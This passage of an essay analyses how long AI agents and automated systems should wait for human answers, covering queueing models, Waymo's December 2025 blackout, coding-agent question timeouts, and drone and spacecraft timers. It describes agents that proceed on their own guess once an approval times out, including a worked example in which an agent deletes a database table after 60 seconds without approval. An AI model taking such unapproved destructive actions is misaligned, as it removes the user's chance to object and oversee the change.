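The result is worse if the agents are copies of the same program with the same costs. Mandelbaum and Shimkin note that identical callers have to split at random between staying and leaving. If c is 1 for every agent, about 40 percent of them hold in equilibrium, because the average wait is then 48 minutes and an agent's expected cost is 60 whether it holds or cancels. The engineer therefore spends nearly 80 percent of her time answering questions without making anyone better off.

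If only 27 percent of the agents held, their average wait would be 22 minutes and their expected cost would be 34. The average cost over all agents would be about 53. But agents that consider only their own costs won't keep to that share, because any agent that cancels could lower its expected cost by joining the queue, even though this would delay the others.

Equilibrium also requires the agents to know the actual length of the wait. Mandelbaum and Shimkin assume that callers have learned this from earlier calls. Copies of one program that share an estimate could easily overcorrect. When the estimate is short, they all hold, so the queue grows and the estimate rises. Then they all cancel and leave the engineer idle. Here, randomising stops identical agents from making the same choice at once, although it was useless to a single agent that knew the distribution of reply times.

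A shared fixed timeout also makes agents cancel when they are at the front of the queue. Suppose every other agent withdraws its request after exactly 30 minutes. An agent that has waited 30 minutes is then next, because everyone who asked earlier has either had an answer or left. Its remaining wait averages at most 20 minutes, ten for the engineer to finish her current request and ten for its own, so with 48 at stake it does better to keep waiting than to cancel.

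An agent that stops waiting and falls back should normally withdraw its question too. If the engineer can answer six questions an hour and two come from agents that have already given up, she can answer only four for the rest. Leaving the question open is harmless only if she has time to spare.

### When to search and when to ask

An agent can also shorten the queue by finding the answer itself. Wang and colleagues model a group of agents that each have one task, which requires some independent work and one missing fact. In their running example, each agent handles a purchase for a manager and doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do one unit of work, but not both. It can also send the manager a question, and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. The manager is available in only some periods and answers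 at most one question in each.

The aim is to minimise the total cost of delay, searches, notifications and answers across all the tasks. A central controller decides what every agent does and which question the manager answers.

When an agent has finished its other work, its best policy depends only on how many searches have failed. The agent sends its question when failures reach one threshold and, while the question is open, stops searching when they reach another. The threshold for asking depends on the cost of notifying the manager. In one example, a period of delay and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. An agent with an open question should then stop searching after five failures.

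| Cost of notifying | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

When the notification cost is low, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while it waits. At a cost of 60, it makes a sixth search before asking, although an agent that had already asked would have stopped after five. The sixth search is worthwhile only before asking, because a successful search then avoids the notification cost.

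One might expect an agent with other work to be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. Suppose one search settles whether the records contain the fact, the chance that they do is 50 percent, and notifying the manager costs 1. The other costs are as before. Working through the model gives these expected costs:

| Work left | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
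| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first. With one unit of work left, it should ask at once, because it can do that work while the manager answers, but searching would delay the work. The chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent.

The advantage of asking at once also depends on the agent being able to withdraw the question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, it would search first even with work left to do. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't judge agents or interfaces only by how rarely they interrupt people. That is right for one agent, but here the agent saves only 0.05 by taking up more of the manager's time. If another equally urgent task is stuck waiting for the manager, each extra answer delays it by two periods on average. If the chance of such a task waiting is 25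 percent, the expected loss is 0.5, ten times the saving.

### Putting a price on attention

Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score for sharing the manager's time is always optimal if it ranks each question only by features of its own task, such as its urgency or the chance that a search will succeed. In their counterexample, the manager is always available, one search settles whether the records contain the fact, and no other work remains.

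| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that the records contain the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the manager should answer A first while B's agent searches, for an expected cost of 6.10 rather than 6.135. Adding C makes it better to answer B first, at 7.36 rather than 7.65. If the manager starts with A, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will still need answers. If the manager starts with B, A's search will probably succeed and leave only C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so ranking tasks by a score computed from each one alone cannot give the right order in both cases.

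The exact solution takes too much computation for large groups, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a *Pairwise Coordination Policy*. It starts with the lowest cost each task would incur if it had the manager to itself, then adds the extra cost each pair of tasks incurs by sharing the manager. For example, if the manager is available half the time and two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period are both waiting for answers, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. The total estimates the future cost. In each period, the controller chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

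The policy is exactly optimal when at most two facts are still missing. When no further search can succeed, so the manager has to answer every remaining question, the policy is within a factor of two of the optimum. There is no such general guarantee while searches can still succeed. Wang and colleagues give a bound for individual cases, but checking it takes about as much computation as solving the problem exactly.

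In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07 percent above the optimum, with a worst case of 1.87 percent. It cost 18 percent less than always asking about the most urgent task first, 31 percent less than asking in random order, and 29 percent less than searching once and then asking.

These rules are crude, so a better comparison is with a controller that plans each task well but ignores the delay each task causes the others. Compared with that controller, the pairwise policy saved only 1.1 percent on average. In simulations with more tasks, the saving grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48. For one person with a handful of agents, most of the benefit comes from deciding sensibly when each agent should search or ask. Accounting for the delay agents cause each other matters more as the group grows.

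The policy also needs a good estimate of how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues set that estimate 20 percentage points too low, the policy's average cost was 0.74 percent above the optimum, compared with 0.53 percent for the controller that ignored congestion. In one case, the policy's cost was 10 percent above the optimum.

Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then carried out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted manager. They had to extract quotes from lists full of outdated ones, compute the total costs, and choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, it saved 11 percent compared with ignoring congestion. Each setting had only ten groups, and the savings varied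 widely, but the mathematical model had predicted a similar saving of 9 percent.

All 640 supplier choices were correct, and the agents always recognised whether a search had succeeded. The test therefore shows that the policy works with real language models on clear documents, but not how well it works when agents misread what they find.

The model's main omission for a waiting agent is that it has no safe fallback and no way to proceed without an answer. An agent can't cancel its purchase or guess the delivery time, so every task stays in the system until someone or something supplies the missing fact. Wang and colleagues suggest adding an option to guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong. The model also assumes that answers are always right and leaves out that people often answer several questions in one sitting.

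The idea of a price also applies to agents that can fall back. Suppose each of the identical agents that gained nothing from the engineer's answers added 26 to its own cost of holding, to account for the delay it causes the others. Agents would then join the queue only until the average wait reached 22 minutes. Nobody pays the 26. The agents only use it to decide whether to join, and this lowers their average cost from 60 to about 53.

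### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis on the streets. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. They then wait for an answer, as Waymo (2026) explained to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service.

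According to Waymo, the first lights failed at noon and the cars operated well for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for replies, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began clearing its cars from the streets.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo issued in the days after the outage. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. But the count leaves out shorter stops, which can also block a junction, as the San Francisco Taxi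 Workers Alliance (2026) objected. The alliance, whose members compete with Waymo, also complained that the company had not disclosed the number of requests or the reply times.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, uses the city's own records. They list 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The agency cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

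Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked more like an "operational management failure" than a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

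### One shock to every request

Waiting for confirmation without a deadline is reasonable when an assistant replies within seconds, but the power cut raised the reply time for every car at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is enough only if the cars need help at different times. If all 829 cars in the area had asked at the same moment and each answer had taken a minute, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes, even with all 70 assistants helping only those cars.

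A modest overload can have a similar effect if it lasts. In an invented example, 25 requests arrive each minute and the assistants can answer 20. After ten minutes, 50 requests are waiting and a new one takes two and a half minutes to reach the front. After 55 minutes, 275 are waiting and a new one takes nearly 14 minutes. This growing delay is why Koopman's point about timing matters. Suspending the service also works better early on, because the cars still have to cross dark junctions on their way back to the depot.

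The harm from delay rose along with the reply time. Other drivers can usually get round one stopped car, but a resident quoted by Fortune saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes on automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Task-by-task priorities fail for the same reason in the model from Wang and colleagues. The fallback also gets worse, since a car can't pull over if another is in its way. Every quantity in the decision to hold then depends on what the other cars are doing.

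One advantage of a shared shock is that a fleet can detect it much faster than a single car can. Suppose replies take an average of one minute normally and ten minutes during an overload, and the chance of an overload is 1 in 1,000. After two minutes without a reply, a single car should still put the chance of an overload at only 0.6 percent. If five cars have each waited two minutes, and their waits are independent apart from the shared overload, the chance is 89 percent. Cars that share data on their waits can therefore change their policy long before a single car would have reason to.

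Waymo's changes after the outage follow this logic. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason the lights are off, so they send fewer requests. This works because hundreds of cars in San Francisco were missing the same fact, and a single message could supply it to all of them. In the model from Wang and colleagues, by contrast, each agent lacks a different fact.

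Waymo also says that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its operations, and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The cutoff for proceeding, cm/(L − B), rises with the average reply time m, which supports such a change. A check that makes sense for a small fleet with idle assistants may do more harm than good for a large one. But cars that ask less often may also make more mistakes. The taxi alliance cites witnesses who saw Waymos drive through dark junctions without stopping that evening.

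The changes would help less if the cars lost their connection. In the first days after the outage, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost mobile service, while Waymo attributes the slow replies to the volume of requests. Fewer requests would shorten a queue, but a car without a connection may never receive the message about the blackout and can only fall back or proceed on its own.

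Outsiders can't easily check how close the system is to another overload. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined to say at a January hearing how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the count of long stops three weeks later. All seven companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help. Without that rate, nobody outside a company can work out how many assistants a fleet needs.

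Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issues that called for new rules. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars at major events and in emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

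## What do deployed systems do when no answer comes?

Coding agents often ask people for help, and several of the best-known ones wait for the answer without a deadline, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. Of the 21 commercial agent systems that Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 15 ask a person to approve individual actions while the agent works. Reorganising a program's login code can set off dozens of these prompts, and people who see that many tend to approve them without reading them. Such approvals are less useful, so they justify a shorter wait.

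### Waiting without a limit

Developers using Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its model Claude, supply a function that passes Claude's requests to the user. Claude calls this function when it needs permission, for example to delete files, or has a question, such as which database to use. According to Anthropic, the agent stays paused until the function returns, and the function can stay pending indefinitely. If the user may take longer to answer than the program can reasonably keep running, the program can save the session, exit and resume when the answer arrives. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, also saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely.

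The toolkit allows a deadline, but the developer has to think of adding one. Because the developer writes the function, it could refuse permission after ten minutes and give the reason, and Claude may then try another approach.

Under these models, an indefinite wait is justified if delay does almost no harm, or if a reply is sure to come and the average wait is short enough. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that delay does little harm. In its 2025 survey of developers of deployed agents, 66 percent of those who answered a question about response times said their application could tolerate minutes or longer. In 15 of 20 case studies, the agent could work in the background, sometimes in hourly or overnight batches. But these figures describe how long users will wait for an agent, and a user who accepts a result in the morning may still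 be annoyed to find that the agent stopped at 6 p.m. to ask a question.

Saving the session makes a long wait less wasteful, because the paused agent uses little computing power and can still use a late answer. Pausing this way is close to falling back while leaving the question open. Unlike with a proper fallback, though, nobody else learns that the job has stopped unless the program sends a notification.

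A late answer can also be out of date. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools in which risky actions need approval. The system saves the exact details of the action, asks for approval and resumes only once the action is approved. The person therefore approves exactly what will run, but the facts behind the request may have changed. If the engineer approves the table deletion after three weeks, a new billing job may have started using the table by then. In that case, the cost after an answer, A, rises during the wait, so the agent should check the table again before deleting it.

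Pan and Hou's system raises an action's risk level by one if it affects more than ten items or can't be undone, and lowers it by one if it affects only one item. This resembles the cutoff for proceeding, which falls as L rises. Pan and Hou also argue that no valid task can stall permanently, because every unfinished state in their protocol has a next step. But a task can still stall if the next step can't be completed, for example because it requires approval from a manager who has left the company.

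### Sixty seconds and then a guess

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can set a time limit when it asks the user a question, according to Mercer (2026) in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, a guide from the software company Aident. If the user hasn't answered when the limit expires, typically after 60 seconds, Codex selects an answer and continues. The limit applies to questions about the task, while permission to run a command or edit a file goes through a separate approval step.

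Anthropic tried something similar in its coding agent, Claude Code. Thariq, the engineer who maintains its question tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He therefore made the agent continue by itself if nobody answered. Other users objected, partly because the changelog didn't mention the change, and he apologised. Anthropic then turned this behaviour off by default. According to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, users can still set a time limit, such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, after which the agent takes whichever option is selected on the screen.

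Cursor, another coding tool, also changed how it handles unanswered questions. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a 2026 thread on its support forum, a user asked for a way to disable the time limit on questions. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said the company had removed the limit and that questions now wait as long as necessary.

A 60-second limit can be close to optimal for a harmless question. Suppose the agent has to choose between two layouts for a web page. Its guess is wrong one time in five, and a wrong guess means 30 minutes of rework. Guessing costs 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average, and a correct answer saves all of it. Suppose also that there is a 40 percent chance that the user is at the keyboard, where she replies in 30 seconds on average, and that otherwise she has gone home. The formula for requests that may never get an answer gives

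T = 0.5 × ln(0.4/0.6 × (6/0.5 − 1)) ≈ 1 minute

The expected cost is 4.7, compared with 6 for guessing at once. Waiting indefinitely would waste the whole night whenever she has gone home.

Now suppose the question is whether to delete the database table, with the usual losses and the same user.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait 60 seconds, then delete | 136 |
| Wait 60 seconds, then cancel | 44.2 |
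| Wait about two minutes, then cancel | 42.5 |

Replacing deletion with cancellation saves about 92, and choosing the best deadline then saves less than 2 more. The Electric Elves agents made the same kind of mistake after their five-minute timeout.

The designer of a question tool doesn't know which sort of question the agent will ask. Thariq wrote that he hadn't intended the tool as a safety gate, but that some users had come to rely on it as one. For them, a timer that is sensible for questions about page layout removes a protection. Mercer suggests telling the agent that, if the user is away, it may take the narrowest option for a read-only research choice but should stop and wait before it deletes, buys or sends anything. This matches the comparison between pL and B, except that Mercer sets no limit on how long the agent should wait in the second case.

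### Timers that respond to the user

A newer version of Codex has a simple state-dependent deadline. Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, reports that a new question shows a countdown, which disappears when the user opens the answer box or starts typing. Someone who is typing will probably answer within seconds, so the hazard rate is now much higher and the agent should keep waiting. In the page-layout example, if she takes 30 seconds on average to finish, each further minute of waiting gains 12 and loses 1. The rule is less effective if she opens the box and is then called away, because the countdown has gone.

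Cursor had the opposite problem. Users reported in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that it sometimes skipped a question while they were typing the answer. A dropped network connection made Cursor lose track of the open question, and the agent received a message that the user had skipped it. One user worked around this by telling the agent to ignore such messages, repeat the question as ordinary text and end its turn. An agent needs to know whether the user declined to answer or never had the chance, because only a refusal is evidence of what the user wants.

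OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, allows ten minutes for some approvals. When Codex delegates a task to OpenClaw, the time limit is fifteen and a half minutes, which covers the approval window and preparing and making the change. The model can't override this limit, whereas in Codex the model decides whether a question gets a timer at all. A fixed limit is safer if silence leads to action, because a model that could shorten the window could leave the person too little time to object.

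Ten minutes would be about right for the database example if answered requests took two minutes on average and about 13 percent of requests never got an answer. It would be much too short for the engineer who takes 30 minutes.

### Other work while the question is open

Vaughan describes the new Codex questions as asynchronous. They collect in a stack, alongside a queue of pending work, and the user can open the stack when convenient. The user can't submit an answer while the conversation is unavailable, so answers can't arrive after the agent has moved on.

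An agent with other useful work loses less by waiting. Suppose it has 40 minutes of work that doesn't depend on the table, and only its idle time counts as delay. Even the engineer who takes 60 minutes on average is then worth waiting for. The agent should hold until the other work runs out at 40 minutes and then cancel, which lowers the expected cost from 60 to 36.6. Other work doesn't help if the clean-up itself is urgent, because the table is still there while the agent waits.

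Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version of January 2026, gives similar advice. It says that stopping for human input can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to reduce this loss, such as asking a question and working productively in the meantime, or making its choices clear and reversible. It advises special caution before potentially destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then. This fits the models, in which the agent waits longer when mistakes and the fallback would both cause large losses, but the constitution doesn't specify how long a pause should last.

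Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has said that an assistant's permission to work autonomously must come with a shutdown timer. The assistant should stop when the timer expires unless a person renews the permission. Stopping is therefore the fallback when no one answers, whereas Codex guesses when a timed question goes unanswered. The two rules can coexist because one limits a whole task and the other a single choice, but using timed questions for permissions would contradict the shutdown rule.

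### How long to keep a paused agent in memory

The server running a waiting agent also has to decide how long to keep the results of processing the conversation so far. In Choi and Joshi's August 2026 study, the server can keep these results in the graphics processor's fast memory, move them to ordinary memory or discard them.

Fast memory is scarce, and when 72 paused agents kept their results there, the server completed 41 percent fewer requests from active users. Discarding the results made a paused agent take about 0.7 seconds to respond instead of 0.07. That delay is hardly noticeable after a half-hour wait, so the main concern should be how much processing time the server uses.

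Choi and Joshi found that keeping one agent's results in fast memory uses 0.0176 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one processor) for each second they stay there. Moving them to ordinary memory and back takes about 0.02 GPU-seconds, and recomputing them takes 1.91. As in the ski rental problem, dividing the one-time amount by the running rate gives the break-even time. For ordinary memory this is 0.02/0.0176, or about one second, so their system moves the results as soon as the agent pauses.

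How long a paused agent's results should stay in ordinary memory depends on the load. In the simulations, this memory had room for 425 agents and waits averaged 30 minutes, so it would fill up if more than about 14 agents paused each minute. Below that critical rate, the results can stay until the person replies. Above it, each paused agent takes space from another, and the time limit falls as the load grows. The formula gives a limit of about 30 minutes at twice the critical rate and 15 minutes at three times.

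The table gives the cost per request in GPU-seconds for several rules. The mixed case is the earlier mixture of one-minute and 59-minute waits.

| Waits | Load | Discard after 10 min | After 30 min | After 60 min | Never | Limit based on load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 2 × critical | 1.373 | 0.999 | 0.937 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
| Mixed | 2 × critical | 0.957 | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.785 | 0.759 |
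| Mixed | 3 × critical | 0.957 | 1.082 | 1.126 | 1.073 | 0.923 |

The best timer depends on the distribution of waits and the load. Never discarding is best for memoryless waits, as the theory predicts. With mixed waits, the best fixed timer is 30 minutes at one load and ten minutes at the other. Choi and Joshi's controller first uses a sample of waits to decide whether to set a limit. At three times the critical load, it does 3.6 percent better than the best fixed timer in their comparison. On a real server with simulated waits, it completed 22 to 52 percent more active requests than existing systems.

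These timers don't show when an agent should give up on a person. If the server discards the results too early, a late reply requires a little extra computation but is just as useful, whereas an agent that cancels too early may lose the whole value of the answer. Choi and Joshi also had no records of how long people take to approve an agent's actions, and they chose 30 minutes as a reference partly because of the Yahoo email data.

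Their test cases give a rough idea of p. They took 2,161 conversations from a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline and shop customers, and stopped each one just before the agent changed a record. The simulated customers approved 93 to 96 percent of these changes. If every refusal meant the change was wrong, p would be 4 to 7 percent. In the database example, an answer is worth most in this range.

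### Models that learn when to check

An agent can also learn from experience how long to wait. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on three simulated computer-cluster jobs, which took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. After starting a job, the model chose how long to sleep before checking whether the job had finished. If it hadn't, the model had to sleep and check again. At the start of each round, the model saw how long the previous round had taken and how many checks the model had made.

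The score for a round was

number of checks × e^(time from completion to discovery ÷ completion time)

so a lower score is better. A model that checks once, at the exact moment of completion, scores 1.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them over the 12 rounds. GPT-5.1 did well from the start, apparently because it could estimate each job's length from the commands. Qwen3-Next slept for 60 seconds every time. This rule gives scores of about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1 for jobs that take exactly their average time, and Qwen3-Next's results were competitive with the other models'. A fixed timer can therefore score well if it suits the range of waits in the test. With five-minute jobs, the same rule would have needed five checks.

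The experiment is weaker evidence that models can discover a good waiting strategy on their own, because the prompt told them to start with a cautious estimate and then reduce it. The score also compares each model with perfect hindsight, and completion times vary at random by about 22 percent of the average, so even the best possible strategy would usually score above 1.

A person may never reply, whereas these jobs always finish and become more likely to finish in the next second as time passes, so the model never has a reason to give up on them. But a person's answer normally reaches the agent as soon as they send it, so the agent doesn't have to guess when to check. An agent learning about one engineer would also get far fewer and less regular observations than a model that restarts the same three jobs.

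### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. When such a system reaches its limits, it issues a *transition demand*, a warning that the driver must take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning must become more insistent within four seconds. The car normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds after issuing the demand before it begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows down in its lane and stops.

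If the car or its automated system fails severely, the car may cut the wait short and begin the manoeuvre at once, because continuing to drive has become dangerous and K could rise quickly.

If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example because its motorway exit is coming up, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. Under the regulation, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in the ten seconds before it brakes and another 163 while braking, so it has to ask at least 524 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, with the same ten seconds, about 200 metres is enough.

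The minimum makes sense if the chance of a response rises during the first few seconds. A driver who was reading has to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. A three-second limit would end the wait just as she was becoming ready. If she still hasn't responded after ten seconds and a stronger warning, she may be asleep or ill, and the chance that she will respond soon has probably fallen. Mandelbaum and Shimkin described this pattern for telephone callers, as a hazard rate that rises and then falls.

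The regulation also makes it less likely that the driver will fail to respond when the car needs help. It requires the system to monitor whether she is available, using signs such as eye and head movements. If she seems unavailable, the system warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it demands that she take over. A coding agent could similarly check that an engineer is on duty before starting a clean-up that may need her approval. The driver can still take over after the car has begun to slow down, so the fallback doesn't immediately rule out a useful answer.

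### Lost links to aircraft and spacecraft

A drone that loses its radio link can't predict when, or whether, the signal will return. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, responds in two stages. By default, a fixed-wing aircraft under its pilot's direct control starts to circle after 1.5 seconds without a signal. The pilot can resume the flight if the signal returns soon, but after five seconds without a signal, the aircraft flies home.

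These times don't change with the phase of the flight, but the action does. If the aircraft is following a planned route by itself, the default is to continue, because it doesn't need the pilot's instructions for the next step. If it is already landing automatically, it completes the landing. Short time limits suit radio links that usually fail either briefly or for a long time. Circling is also a small disruption, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would if the aircraft flew home immediately.

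Spacecraft wait much longer. NASA's *Basics of Space Flight* describes a *command-loss timer*, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth and might be set to a week. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft responds as if its receiver or another part of the command system has failed, and tries its backup equipment.

The assumption can be wrong. In April 1978, controllers sent no commands to Voyager 2 for a week, and the spacecraft switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to have a fault. The main receiver later failed for good, so Voyager 2 has depended on the faulty one ever since. A command-loss timer should therefore be longer than any gap that controllers plan to leave between commands. If they expect daily contact before a planetary encounter but contact only every few weeks during a long cruise, the timer should have a different setting for each phase. Controllers can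 change the setting in advance, so the spacecraft doesn't need to work out a new deadline itself.

### Rules compared with optimised policies

The systems differ more in what they do when time runs out than in how they choose the time.

| System | Limit on the wait | What can change the limit | Assumption that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | none | the developer's own code | delay costs little, or a reply is sure to come soon enough |
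| Codex timed questions | typically 60 seconds | the user starts to answer | the user is either present or gone, and a wrong guess is cheap |
| OpenClaw approvals | ten minutes | nothing the model writes | most replies come within a few minutes |
| Choi and Joshi's server | none, or a limit based on load | the number of paused agents | short and long waits are mixed, and memory is scarce |
| UN Regulation 157 | at least ten seconds | a severe failure | drivers need several seconds to become ready |
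| ArduPilot aircraft | 1.5 seconds, then five | the operator's settings | lost signals return almost at once or stay lost |
| Command-loss timer | a week in NASA's example | commands from Earth | a long silence means that equipment has failed |

Only the Codex timer, the server and the car change their limits during operation, and each responds to just one or two conditions. None of these systems appears to estimate p, L and the hazard rate for each request and use them to calculate a deadline, as it would need to do to follow the models.

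There also seems to be no published test comparing the approval timers in current coding agents with an optimised policy. Choi and Joshi come closest. They compared fixed timers with one that depends on load, but they used artificial waits and didn't calculate the best possible policy. Schurr and colleagues compared optimised policies with simple rules in the simulated city fire, but the human was simulated too. A proper comparison for coding agents would need records of how long people take to answer and what happened after each wait, which the companies behind these products don't appear to have published.
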